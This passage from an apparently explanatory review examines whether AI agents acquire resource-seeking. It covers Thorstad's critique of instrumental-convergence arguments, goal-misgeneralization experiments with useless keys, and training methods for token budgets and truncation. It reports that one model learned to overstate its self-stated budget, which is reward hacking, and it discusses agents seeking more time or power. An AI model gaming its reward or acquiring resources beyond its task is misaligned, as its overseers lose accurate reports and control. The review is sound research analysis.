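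The count also depends on how one divides the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that entering it is optimal under most reward arrangements. In the time-limit example, dividing "stopped" into three harmless variants would make stopping optimal in three-fifths of the arrangements. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the variants alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but notes that accepting it means abandoning the method of counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

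Bostrom also infers what an agent will pursue from what would help it. Thorstad says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other things matter to him too. An agent might similarly recognise that a longer timeout would help but leave the limit alone because the user set it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine agents whose basic desires are chosen at random. Such agents are biased toward choices that leave less to chance and toward preserving their own desires, which supports part of Bostrom's claim. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds that these agents tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering people might not help them do so, because they would then have fewer agents to interact with.

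These criticisms apply mainly to the prediction that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, and less to the idea that an agent will sometimes try to get another hour. Thorstad finds it unsurprising that agents would try to put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals.

Even if the thesis is correct, it supports instrumental reasoning rather than acquired resource-seeking. An agent could work out in each new task that time is useful, and still lose interest in it once the task was finished. The theorem also cannot explain an agent that gives up reward to collect something useless, because an optimal policy would not do that.

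### Keys and chests

Small trained agents have sought extra resources. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play a maze game with keys and chests. The agent picked up keys by reaching them, used up one key to open each chest, and was rewarded only for opening chests.

In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test reversed the ratio, so a maze with five chests and ten keys, for example, had five useless keys. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A corner of the screen displayed pictures of the keys it already held, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those. Langosco and colleagues describe the collecting as routine but do not count the surplus keys.

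The detours brought no extra reward and lowered the agent's discounted reward by delaying its visits to the chests. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: the agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach. They suggest the agent had learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This habit worked well when keys were scarce. It may also have been easier to learn, because the agent came across keys more often than it earned rewards.

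Keys were useful in the game only as a means to something else, yet the agent kept pursuing them when it had no use for more, to its own disadvantage. In that sense a means had become an end. During training, "collect keys" and "collect keys when you need them" led to much the same behaviour, so the agent had little reason to distinguish them.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the game that shows the difference clearly. With three keys and ten chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake picks them up somewhat too early but still goes on to the chests. With ten keys and three chests, it takes long detours for keys it can't use. An episode ends when no more chests can be opened, so this version tests whether the agent will take detours for surplus keys, but not whether it will keep collecting them after the task is done.

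An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to testing what happens when a need disappears. Agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. One agent had trained on 25-step episodes, which usually ended with monsters still around, and another on 200-step episodes. In longer tests, the agents often destroyed all the monsters, so the shields no longer had a use. The agent trained on short episodes adjusted only partly, collecting somewhat fewer shields than before but still more than the other agent.

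A little variety in training may prevent this kind of error. In another game, Langosco and colleagues always placed a coin at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When they placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. Developers might similarly include tasks in which extra time or tokens are available but useless, so that collecting them no longer increases reward.

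### Animals that work for exchangeable objects

Animals can also learn to value something for what it gets them. In exchange experiments, apes and monkeys trade an object, such as a plastic counter, for food. Psychologists call these objects tokens, but they are unrelated to a language model's units of text. *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*, a study of wild macaques that take objects and trade them for food, describes such an object as a secondary conditioned reinforcer, meaning that it has no value to the animal until the animal learns to associate it with food or another reward.

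Animals don't always make good use of counters they can trade for food. *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward* reviews experiments in which some capuchins and chimpanzees could add up the value of several counters, and others in which monkeys failed to plan ahead to get the most food. *Captive chimpanzee foraging in a social setting* describes tests in which six chimpanzees could take as many of 150 counters as they liked and trade them for carrots nearby or grapes further away. Taking a lot of counters would not show that a chimpanzee valued them for their own sake, because it could trade each one for food.

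Stopping the exchange is more informative. Animals then usually work less and less for the objects and eventually give up, a process called extinction. This can take some time, especially if the exchange had worked only some of the time, so an animal that keeps collecting on the first day may not have learned that the exchange is over. If it keeps collecting after plenty of chances to learn this, that is better evidence that it is attracted to the objects themselves.

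A deployed language model, by contrast, can take account of new information within a conversation, but its trained parameters normally stay fixed. If training had made extra tokens attractive to the model, that attraction would not gradually fade once the tokens stopped being useful. Developers would have to retrain the model to remove it.

Further training might not remove an attraction to budget either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained copies of them to find a different object, with 3 million steps in each stage. They measured preferences by placing each agent in mazes with two objects and recording which it reached first, 100 times for every pair. The agents still tended to favour features of their first goal, even when those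 features had no part in the second. This shows that a learned preference can persist after the reward that produced it is gone, but the objects were goals rather than resources, so the experiment doesn't show that an attraction to budget would last.

### Tests on language models

Thorstad doubts that a language model would repeat the mistake with the keys, because it has learned from text about almost every subject and can explain why hoarding keys is pointless. When Thorstad put the idea to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it rejected the idea as inefficient, but a model's answer about a strategy is weak evidence of what it would do.

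Gopher, an early language model from DeepMind, had already made a similar mistake on a simpler task. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts a test in which Gopher evaluated mathematical expressions and could ask for the values of unknown variables. It asked questions even when the expression contained no variables, because it had learned to ask at least one question whether or not it needed an answer.

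*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test similar to the keys experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model. The model moved one square at a time through a fully visible maze. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Of its moves off the best route, 75 per cent were toward the key.

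In another maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. A model with no preference would take that route about half the time, so this is a moderate bias. The model reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in an identical maze without a key.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model was following associations from its training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. This explanation fits imitation better than a habit learned from rewards in this maze, because the researchers had not trained the model on the maze. Pursuing a useless resource is therefore not enough to establish acquired resource-seeking in a language model, since the model may have learned the association from text.

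A temporary aim can also persist within a single conversation. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated investment fund whose overall goal was to reduce carbon emissions. They instructed the models to maximise profit first, as a means to that goal, and to switch once the fund reached a target. They then measured whether the models bought low-emission shares and sold the others.

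Models that had pursued profit for longer were worse at switching back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the overall goal after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs, some of which followed 64 steps of profit-seeking. Models were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones. These models are now old, and Arike and colleagues warned that their test was already too simple to measure drift reliably in the strongest of them.

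To find the cause of the drift, they replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long block of repeated text, and drift was mostly much lower. When they replaced the model's earlier responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of such responses. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of the conversation rather than coming to value profit, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

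An agent that keeps requesting tokens after its task is done might likewise be repeating what it did a few steps earlier. A tester could check by starting the next task in a new conversation, which removes the recent pattern but leaves any tendency that came from training. The tester could then compare the model before and after reinforcement learning under a budget. If only the later version gave something up for tokens it had no use for, even in unrelated tasks that didn't mention a deadline, imitation would be a poor explanation.

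## Training models to keep to a length

Comparing the same model before and after training under a budget requires a training method that takes length into account. Researchers have developed many, mostly for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Much of this working can be unnecessary. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of one such model, describes a problem in which a woman's computer restarts 40 per cent of the way through a download and she has to begin again. R1 correctly found that the download takes 160 minutes in all, then spent several more rounds reconsidering whether she had to start over.

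R1 tends to exceed a budget stated in the prompt, so *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also tried adding a reward for keeping to a budget when training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a number puzzle called CountDown. Other researchers have developed this approach much further. Most of their models have about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), far fewer than the leading commercial models. Nearly all the training problems are mathematical.

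### An exact target

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction to each problem, such as "Think for 2000 tokens", with a target drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − α × |target length − actual length|

where the multiplier α was 0.0003. With a target of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of exactly that length earns 1. A correct answer of 1,000 tokens earns 1 − 0.0003 × 1,000 = 0.7, and so does a correct answer of 3,000. An incorrect answer of 2,000 tokens earns 0.

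The multiplier is small, but a large enough miss can outweigh correctness. If the target is 100 tokens, a correct answer of 3,900 tokens earns −0.14, which is less than an incorrect answer of 100 tokens earns. Unlike a pass-or-fail reward, the penalty also lets the model learn from problems it never solves, because failures of different lengths earn different rewards and training favours the ones closest to the target.

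Of the designs in this section, this one comes closest to a set point, because it penalises answers that are too short as well as those that are too long. It matches homeostatic theory almost exactly. Let drive be 0.0003 times the distance from the target length. With a target of 2,000 tokens, drive is 0.6 before the model writes anything. It falls by 0.6 over a 2,000-token answer, and by 0.3 over an answer of 1,000 or 3,000 tokens. These totals differ from L1's length penalties only by the starting 0.6, which is the same for every attempt at that prompt and cancels when the training method compares attempts. Rewarding the total drop in drive, without discounting, would therefore train the model in the same way.

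Answer length is very different from the needs an animal regulates, however. An animal that is too warm can cool down, but an answer can only get longer, so a model that has passed its target can only stop. The model receives its reward only at the end and gets no count of its length along the way. A larger target requires the model to write more, even when a short answer would have been correct, so raising the target is not like replenishing a supply.

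Aggarwal and Welleck started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model, and trained it for 700 steps on a set of 40,000 maths problems. On maths tests with targets from 512 to 3,600 tokens, the average answer length was within about 3 per cent of the target. Long and short answers can cancel out in this average, so individual answers may have missed by more. On tests outside maths, the error was between 20 and 40 per cent. The larger errors came mainly on questions that had a long target but needed little reasoning, as in the general-knowledge test MMLU. The model probably stopped short of the target on these questions, although its reward in training had favoured padding.

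The exact-target model was about 1 percentage point less accurate than the same model trained without length control. With only 512 or 1,024 tokens, the exact-target model solved 20 to 25 percentage points more problems than s1, an earlier method that controls length by cutting the reasoning off or inserting the word "Wait" to prolong it. The trained model had also learned to use extra length for checking and self-correction, and words associated with these were about twice as frequent in answers of 4,096 tokens as in answers of 512.

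The same reward proved harder to apply to a larger model. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used it in *INTELLECT-2*, with the same multiplier, to train the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B on coding problems as well as maths. They simplified the task by using only a few target lengths, which ranged from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens in one run and from 2,000 to 10,000 in the main one. The model solved more problems as training went on, but the length penalty fell much more slowly than in their trials with smaller models. Both runs ended before the model could keep precisely to a budget.

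### A maximum length

Users often care only that an answer isn't too long. Aggarwal and Welleck trained their exact-target model for another 120 steps with a second reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) × [0.5 + α × (maximum length − actual length)]

They limited the part in square brackets to between 0 and 1. Suppose the maximum is 2,000 tokens and α is again 0.0003. A correct answer gets a reward of 0.5 at 2,000 tokens, 0.8 at 1,000 and 0.2 at 3,000. The reward reaches its highest value, 1, at about 333 tokens and falls to zero at about 3,667. An incorrect answer gets no reward at any length.

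The reward works more like a penalty on each token, so this "maximum" is not a cutoff, despite its name. The reward has no set point, because shortening a correct answer never lowers its reward. Aggarwal and Welleck chose a gradual penalty because they found that the training method needed one to learn from.

The resulting model matched the accuracy of the version trained without length control, in some cases with half the tokens of the exact-target model. Across four maths tests, it averaged 47.8 per cent with 816 tokens per answer, while GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, averaged 45.6 per cent with 840. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a commercial reasoning model from the South Korean company Naver that was trained with both rewards. Its developers used the exact-target reward for about 300 steps to teach the model to control its length, then the maximum-length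 reward for about 100 to teach it to be brief. The limits ranged from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### Reminders of the remaining budget

L1 states the target length once, at the start. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *BudgetThinker* that a model needs reminders. As the model reasons, their software inserts special markers into its text showing that seven-eighths of the budget remain, then six-eighths, and so on down to one-eighth. The markers give the model a signal of the current level, which animals have and L1 lacks.

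The model first learned to imitate worked solutions labelled with budgets. Wen and colleagues set each budget by rounding the solution's length up to the next multiple of 50, so that the examples usually finished slightly early and did not teach padding. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of 0.7 for a correct answer, 0.15 for the right format and up to 0.15 for length. The length part was 0.15 times

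length score = 1 − γ × ((budget − actual length) ÷ budget)²

with a minimum of 0. The factor γ was 1 for an answer within the budget and 16 for one that exceeded it. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, an answer of 1,000 scores 0.75. So does an answer of 2,250, and at 2,500 the score is 0. Overshooting by 250 tokens thus costs as much as undershooting by 1,000. Since length contributes so little to the total, no incorrect answer can outscore a correct one.

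The squared penalty resembles the squared-deficit version of drive, and the lopsidedness has a parallel in the foraging models, where too little stored energy is more dangerous than too much. But the markers can only help the model pace its use of the tokens it has, not obtain more.

Wen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a budget of 6,000 tokens, then lowered the budget in stages to 2,000. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It finished within a 2,000-token budget on 47.0 per cent of problems after the first stage and 86.8 per cent after the last. A final round of training with mixed budgets then reduced this to 79.8 per cent but raised accuracy with a 10,000-token budget from 85.2 to 87.4 per cent. How often the model kept to a budget therefore depended on which budgets had been used most recently in training.

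BudgetThinker was 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the original model on two maths tests, averaged over a range of budgets. On the much harder problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, it gained little, scoring 16.25 per cent against 14.80 with 2,000 tokens and 28.90 against 28.88 with 10,000. The method worked less well without the markers, and a marker every 50 tokens was worse than one every 250. Pacing is useful under a plain budget too, so the markers' benefit is not evidence that the model has a need like those animals regulate.

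### A budget the model states for itself

Unlike every design described so far, *SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) had the model choose its own budget. The model read the problem, wrote down how many tokens it would need, and then answered. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and how well its length matched the stated budget, with a deduction of 0.4 if that budget was longer than the original model's correct answer. If the original model had failed the problem, any budget was acceptable, so the pressure to be brief applied only to problems the original model could already solve.

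Li and colleagues accepted any length within a certain percentage of the budget the model stated, and gave a correct answer the highest reward at the bottom of that range. When they kept the range wide, the model first learned to match its budget to its answers, but later in training it began to overstate the budget. Suppose the tolerance is 50 per cent and the model can solve a problem in 500 tokens. If it states a budget of 500, it earns 0.75. If it states 1,000, the same answer falls at the bottom of the permitted range and earns 1, provided that the original model's answer took at least 1,000 tokens. Li and colleagues describe the overstatement as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

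The model stated larger budgets than it used because the reward favoured doing so, and it had no use for the surplus. Someone who saw only the growing budgets might mistake this for acquired resource-seeking. Narrowing the tolerance removes most of the incentive to overstate. At 10 per cent, the best budget to state for a 500-token answer is about 556. Li and colleagues did this by tightening the tolerance steadily during training. They did not continue training the model that had learned to overstate, so their results don't show whether the habit would have persisted once the reward stopped favouring it.

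The final 1.5-billion-parameter model shortened its answers by an average of 61 per cent, but the length rewards did not cause all of the reduction. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, a version rewarded only for correctness and format scored 84.6 per cent with 1,258 tokens, almost the same as the full method's 84.1 per cent with 1,232. The length rewards had a much larger effect on AIME, where they reduced the average answer from 11,095 tokens to 4,288.

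Li and colleagues also found that, in a sample of 381 arithmetic problems that both the model and the original solved, 96 per cent of the reductions came from dropping filler such as "Let me check". Among the model's much shorter answers, 173 were correct where the original had been wrong, and 20 were wrong where the original had been correct. In one of those 20, the model set up an equation for the number of fish in two tanks, but counted only one tank and got 14 instead of 7.

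### A price that adjusts during training

A fixed multiplier such as 0.0003 is a guess. If it is too low, the model ignores length, and if it is too high, accuracy suffers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, let the training procedure find the multiplier. They chose a budget *B* for the average length of the model's answers and used the reward

reward = task reward − λ × (tokens over budget ÷ *B*)

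An answer within the budget has no deduction. If *B* is 2,000 and λ (lambda) is 0.2, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens earns 0.9, while correct answers of 500 and 2,000 tokens both earn 1. After each batch of answers, the procedure adjusts λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (average length ÷ *B* − 1)

where η (eta) sets the speed of adjustment. With η at 0.01, a batch that averages 2,600 tokens raises λ by 0.003, and one that averages 1,800 lowers it by 0.001. The procedure keeps λ at or above zero and below a ceiling, so that a long correct answer always beats an incorrect one. In economic terms, λ is an estimate of the budget's shadow price.

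This is a feedback controller, like a thermostat, but it can only push answers to be shorter. When they are shorter than the budget, λ falls toward zero and nothing pushes them to become longer. More importantly, the controller is entirely part of the training algorithm. The prompts don't mention *B*, the model never receives λ, and the controller is gone once training ends.

The tests suggest that the model did not learn to hold its average length near the budget without the controller. Trained with a budget of 2,000 tokens, it averaged 1,556 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 3,976 on AIME. Training had held the average near 2,000 only for the mixture of problems it used. The model had learned to write more briefly, but it still wrote more on harder problems.

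LACONIC used 52 per cent fewer tokens than the original DeepScaleR model across four maths tests (2,462 instead of 5,176), and its accuracy fell only from 51.06 to 50.28 per cent. Much of that reduction in tokens may have little to do with λ. When Liu and colleagues trained the same model by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no length term in the reward, its answers still shrank to 3,484 tokens, probably because answers were limited to 4,000 tokens during training and those that reached the limit would usually fail. This model's accuracy fell further, to 48.40 per cent, so LACONIC did better on both measures. With a smaller budget, *B* = 1,000, LACONIC's answers averaged 1,643 tokens and its accuracy fell to 47.05 per cent.

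An earlier version of the reward applied λ to the whole difference between the answer's length and the budget, so an answer under the budget earned a bonus. With a budget of 1,500 tokens and λ at 0.2, an incorrect answer of 150 tokens would earn 0.18, while an incorrect answer of 1,500 would earn nothing. Early in training, the model began giving extremely short, useless answers. By the end, however, it averaged 3,281 tokens on the tests, compared with 2,119 for the model trained with the corrected reward.

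### Several problems with one budget

Another way to encourage brevity is to limit the total number of tokens without penalizing their use. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a model three problems at once and 5,120 tokens in total to solve them. The reward depended only on how many answers were correct and whether they were in the right format. If the model used 4,000 tokens on the first problem, it had only 1,120 left for the other two, but it earned no extra reward for leaving tokens unused.

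This is almost purely a budget. Saving a token matters only because another problem may need it, and there is no set point for token use.

Yang and colleagues then tested the trained models on single problems, allowing up to 32,768 tokens for each. A 1.5-billion-parameter model used 40 to 63 per cent fewer tokens than before on five maths tests. A 4-billion-parameter model used 16 to 32 per cent fewer and became more accurate on all five. Yang and colleagues say in the abstract that accuracy held or improved throughout, but the smaller model's accuracy fell by 6.7 percentage points on AIME and 3.8 on MATH-500. AIME has only 30 problems, so the smaller model's drop there represents two problems and the larger model's 13.3-point gain represents four.

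For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained the smaller model with a length penalty equal to the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum. They weighted accuracy either two or five times as heavily as this penalty. In both versions, accuracy fell to zero as the answers got shorter. Yang and colleagues conclude that hard limits are fundamentally better than penalties.

That conclusion is too broad, because L1, BudgetThinker and LACONIC all used length penalties without collapsing. Even with the lighter weighting, a fully correct answer of the maximum length would have received a higher reward than an empty one, so collapsing did not maximise reward. A more likely cause is that this kind of training compares attempts at the same prompt. When every attempt is wrong, a per-token penalty gives the shortest one the highest reward, and training pushes the model toward it. LACONIC's early version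 had the same flaw. The stable designs avoid it in different ways. L1's maximum-length reward gives every incorrect answer zero, LACONIC's final version treats all answers within the budget alike, and the exact-target reward penalises answers that are too short.

### Which problems and which steps to penalise

A uniform length penalty also doesn't depend on how much the tokens help. Yang and colleagues describe a method called ALP, which penalizes length more on problems that the model solves more often. If the penalty is proportional to the success rate, each token is penalized eight times as heavily on a problem the model solves in all eight attempts as on one it solves once in eight. This follows the logic of a shadow price, since extra reasoning is usually more useful when success is still in doubt.

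The penalty can also vary within a single answer. A method called DECS treats the necessary first part of the reasoning differently from the computation that follows it. Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, built on DECS by dividing each answer into chunks and using a small text classifier to label each chunk as working out an approach, carrying out a calculation, or revising. They reduced the length penalty by 10 per cent for chunks that only worked out an approach, and raised it by 10 per cent for chunks that repeated an earlier sentence word for word. For a correct answer of 8,192 tokens, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, the adjustment would change the basic penalty from 0.05 to 0.045 or 0.055.

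These small changes shortened answers only slightly. Chen and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models and sampled 16 answers to each of 1,379 maths and science questions. Average length was 3.1 per cent lower than with DECS, falling from 7,188 tokens to 6,963. Accuracy stayed at about 62.07 per cent, while the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the 16 rose from 86.1 to 87.7 per cent. Penalising repetition alone barely shortened answers, so the labels seem to have contributed. This training teaches a model to treat some tokens as more worth writing than others, which is hard to describe as a general concern for how many tokens it uses.

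### What brevity costs

Several of these studies tested their models on MATH or MATH-500 and on one year's AIME problems, so their results can be roughly compared. Each cell shows the result before and after length training.

| Method and size of model | MATH accuracy (%) | MATH tokens | AIME accuracy (%) | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-stated budget, 1.5 billion | 74.9 → 78.5 | 5,327 → 2,327 | 22.2 → 21.1 | 14,444 → 4,288 |
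| Adjusting price, 1.5 billion | 85.9 → 85.6 | 3,019 → 1,556 | 38.8 → 34.8 | 8,140 → 3,976 |
| Shared budget, 1.5 billion | 91.4 → 87.6 | 3,099 → 1,868 | 40.0 → 33.3 | 8,482 → 3,173 |
| Shared budget, 4 billion | 97.0 → 97.4 | 5,136 → 3,713 | 70.0 → 83.3 | 20,773 → 17,498 |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because they start from different models and use AIME problems from different years. The three smallest models all lost accuracy on AIME as their answers became less than half as long. The 4-billion-parameter model shortened its AIME answers by only 16 per cent and did not lose accuracy. Some of the text that the smaller models dropped may have helped them solve the hardest problems.

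### Does the habit last outside the trained format?

The designs differ on the questions that separate a bodily need from a plain budget.

| Design | What does the model know about its budget? | Can it get more tokens? | Does writing too little cost reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact target | The target, at the start | No | Yes |
| Maximum length | The maximum, at the start | No | No |
| Reminders | The budget and what remains of it | No | Yes, but less than writing too much |
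| Self-stated budget | The figure it has written down | It can state a higher figure at the start | Yes, below the permitted range |
| Adjusting price | Nothing | No | No |
| Shared budget | Only that several problems need answers | No | No |

Nothing carries over from one answer to the next in any of them, and running out of tokens ends only the attempt. The exact-target reward comes closest to a set point, but it lacks both a running count and any way to correct an overshoot. BudgetThinker adds the count. A designer could also build a task in which the model has to find and use extra tokens, but these experiments included no such task.

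If training gave a model a lasting preference for short answers, the model should still write them where the trained reward no longer applies. Yang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this. In training, the model had three problems to solve at a time, with about 1,700 tokens for each. In the test, it had one problem and 32,768 tokens, and it still wrote much less than the original model. The model trained with LACONIC also kept its answers short on new subjects. On tests of science, law-school reasoning and general knowledge, its answers were 44 per cent shorter than those of the model trained without a length term, and its accuracy was 31.7 per cent, compared with 32.3 per cent.

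Yang and colleagues describe their model as having an "intrinsic awareness of resource pressure". But a single problem with a generous limit creates hardly any pressure, so if the model still writes briefly, a fixed habit of working more directly explains the result better than awareness of a shortage. Even without this training, the original model used 8,482 tokens for a single AIME problem and 2,458 per problem when it had five to solve together. Shorter answers to a batch of problems therefore don't, by themselves, show that the model learned anything from the shared budget.

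None of these studies reports offering a trained model a choice about length in which it would have to give something up. They measure how much the model writes and how often it is right. These measurements show that rewards can produce precise control of length, general brevity and inflated requests for budget, but they do not establish that the model values tokens, since a model that had only learned a terser style would produce the same figures.

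If these rewards did create a lasting preference, it would more likely be for using fewer tokens than for collecting them. A tester could check by giving the model a hard problem with no length target and offering it extra reasoning that clearly improves its chances. A model that only has a terse style should accept once it recognises the benefit, while one that had come to avoid using tokens as an end in itself would refuse, even if it failed more often as a result.

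## How agent training handles time limits and tool-call caps

A coding agent may still be running tests when it reaches its turn cap, or a slow command may use up the time for the whole attempt. The harness then cuts the episode off before the task has ended, which is called truncation. Developers can score a truncated episode as a failure, lower the reward gradually near the limit, or leave the episode out of the training update. Some test whatever the agent had produced by the cutoff. These choices affect whether a model learns to finish early, disregard the limit, or work right up to it.

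### Answers that run too long

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scores a correct answer to a maths problem 1 and an incorrect one −1. By default, an answer that reached the maximum length received a penalty. The DAPO team objected that this can penalise sound reasoning just for being long, which may confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid.

They first tried leaving truncated answers out of the update, which they call overlong filtering. Training became more stable, and the score of a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME rose from 30 to 36 per cent. They also designed a gradual penalty, which they added to the score for correctness:

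length penalty = (16,384 − length) ÷ 4,096, for lengths from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens

The model can write at most 20,480 tokens, and only answers near that limit are penalised. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens has a penalty of −0.5 and so earns 0.5. A correct answer at the maximum length earns 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong one. Adding this penalty after one other change raised the AIME score from 38 to 41 per cent.

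These gains may not carry over to other tasks. *VL Norm* (2025) compared the two treatments on the number puzzle CountDown with a 3-billion-parameter model, and neither helped. Filtering led to the longest answers, probably because it removed the penalty for going over the limit, and the gradual penalty led to the shortest. Researchers still use the gradual penalty. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), for example, applies it with a zone of 2,048 tokens.

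### Eight attempts, two of them cut short

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a program. Three succeed, three finish with a faulty repair, and two reach the limit. One of the two that reached the limit had already repaired the program but was still running tests. One of the three successes finished late, halfway through the zone where a gradual penalty applies.

The table shows each attempt's advantage, calculated with the formula from the first section and rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The gradual penalty reaches 1 at the limit. In the last column, the harness tests the unfinished work and gives a working repair half the usual reward.

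| Attempt | Score as failure | Penalise gradually | Leave out of update | Test at half reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two early successes | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.21 |
| One late success | +1.29 | +0.60 | +1.29 | +1.21 |
| Three finished failures | −0.77 | −0.09 | −0.77 | −0.94 |
| Truncated, program repaired | −0.77 | −1.46 | No effect | +0.13 |
| Truncated, program not repaired | −0.77 | −1.46 | No effect | −0.94 |

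When truncation counts as failure, training discourages the choices that led to a working repair as strongly as those that led to a faulty one. The gradual penalty discourages these choices even more, while a run that finishes but fails is now treated as close to neutral. A model can then improve its reward by submitting something before the limit, whether or not it works. The effect is milder with DAPO's own scores, because the gap between the scores for right and wrong answers is twice as large.

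In this example, leaving out the two truncated attempts doesn't change the advantages of the other six, because the average still includes the truncated attempts' zeros. If the developer also removed those zeros from the average, the successes would have an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. Either way, the model learns nothing directly from hitting the limit. Training still indirectly favors finishing, since only attempts that finish can be reinforced.

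### Coding agents that succeed without submitting

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) extended DAPO's filtering to agents. The project trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,500 software repair tasks. It excluded from training every run that filled the context window, reached the maximum number of steps or took longer than 20 minutes, so it did not penalise the agent for reaching these limits. It did penalise slow code, giving a repair no reward if its tests took longer than five minutes.

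Together AI argues for ignoring a truncated run even when its code works. An agent may stumble on a correct repair in its first ten steps and then change unrelated files without noticing that it has succeeded, and rewarding that run would reinforce the aimless edits too. In a comparison on a smaller model, filtering out truncated runs prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. The company also credits filtering with making the agent think less at each step and take more steps, but its evidence is a single training run with filtering on, so something else may have caused the change.

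*SWE-Master* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Early in training, about 20 per cent of runs hit a limit, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests without submitting its repair. These runs received no reward, and training eventually collapsed. The developers tested the repairs from these runs and found that 24.3 per cent worked, so they made the harness submit the current code at the cutoff and gave a working repair half the normal reward. An agent could still earn more by submitting in time, but it no longer lost the whole reward for a working repair if it kept checking.

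Under a cap of 150 turns, the agent trained with reinforcement learning most often ran for 120 to 140 turns. The version trained only by imitation, on examples that excluded runs of more than 100 turns, tended to submit earlier. Reinforcement learning also raised the share of problems solved from 57.8 to 61.4 per cent, so at least some of the extra turns probably helped. A later round of imitation training, with a new tool for navigating code, reduced the average run from 111 turns to 92 and left the success rate almost unchanged at 61.0 per cent. Further training could therefore shorten runs, although the new tool may account for part of the reduction.

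Partial credit can further encourage long runs. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to work in a computer terminal. When a run finished or reached a limit, the harness ran a set of checks, and the reward was the number passed divided by 20. Passing six checks earned 0.3, and passing one more added 0.05, so the agent had reason to continue as long as it could make progress.

In earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, this reward made the number of turns grow uncontrollably. The final, larger model went from 10.4 to about 20.7 turns per run, then levelled off as its test results improved. Yang and colleagues had also tried subtracting a length penalty from the reward, but runs grew beyond 50 turns without levelling off. T1's training software also applied a hidden time limit. It started more runs than needed and cancelled the slowest once enough had finished,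 which excluded slow runs from training without penalising them.

*Long-MDR* (2026), a recipe for training research agents, penalises hitting the cap only when the run fails, so an agent has no reason to avoid the cap itself as long as it gets the answer. Repeating a search lowers the reward even if the final answer is correct.

### Learning about a clock the agent can't see

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) uses a game with two states to show what an agent loses when it can't tell how much time is left. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. If the game lasts ten steps, jumping on the last step earns a total of 1, while jumping on the first earns 1 − 9 = −8. An agent that sees the remaining time can learn to wait until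 the last step to jump. Without that information, every moment in A looks the same, and the best the agent can do is stay there.

In another of their games, a driver behind a slow queue has to reach an exit nine places ahead. At each step, staying in the queue gives a 50 per cent chance of advancing, while overtaking gives an 80 per cent chance of advancing and a 10 per cent chance of a crash that ends the game. An agent with a clock learned to vary its risk-taking with the distance and time left, whereas agents without one could learn only a fixed pattern of risks for each position. This result matches the earlier account of why a short budget favours a gamble, and the agent needed no set point to do this.

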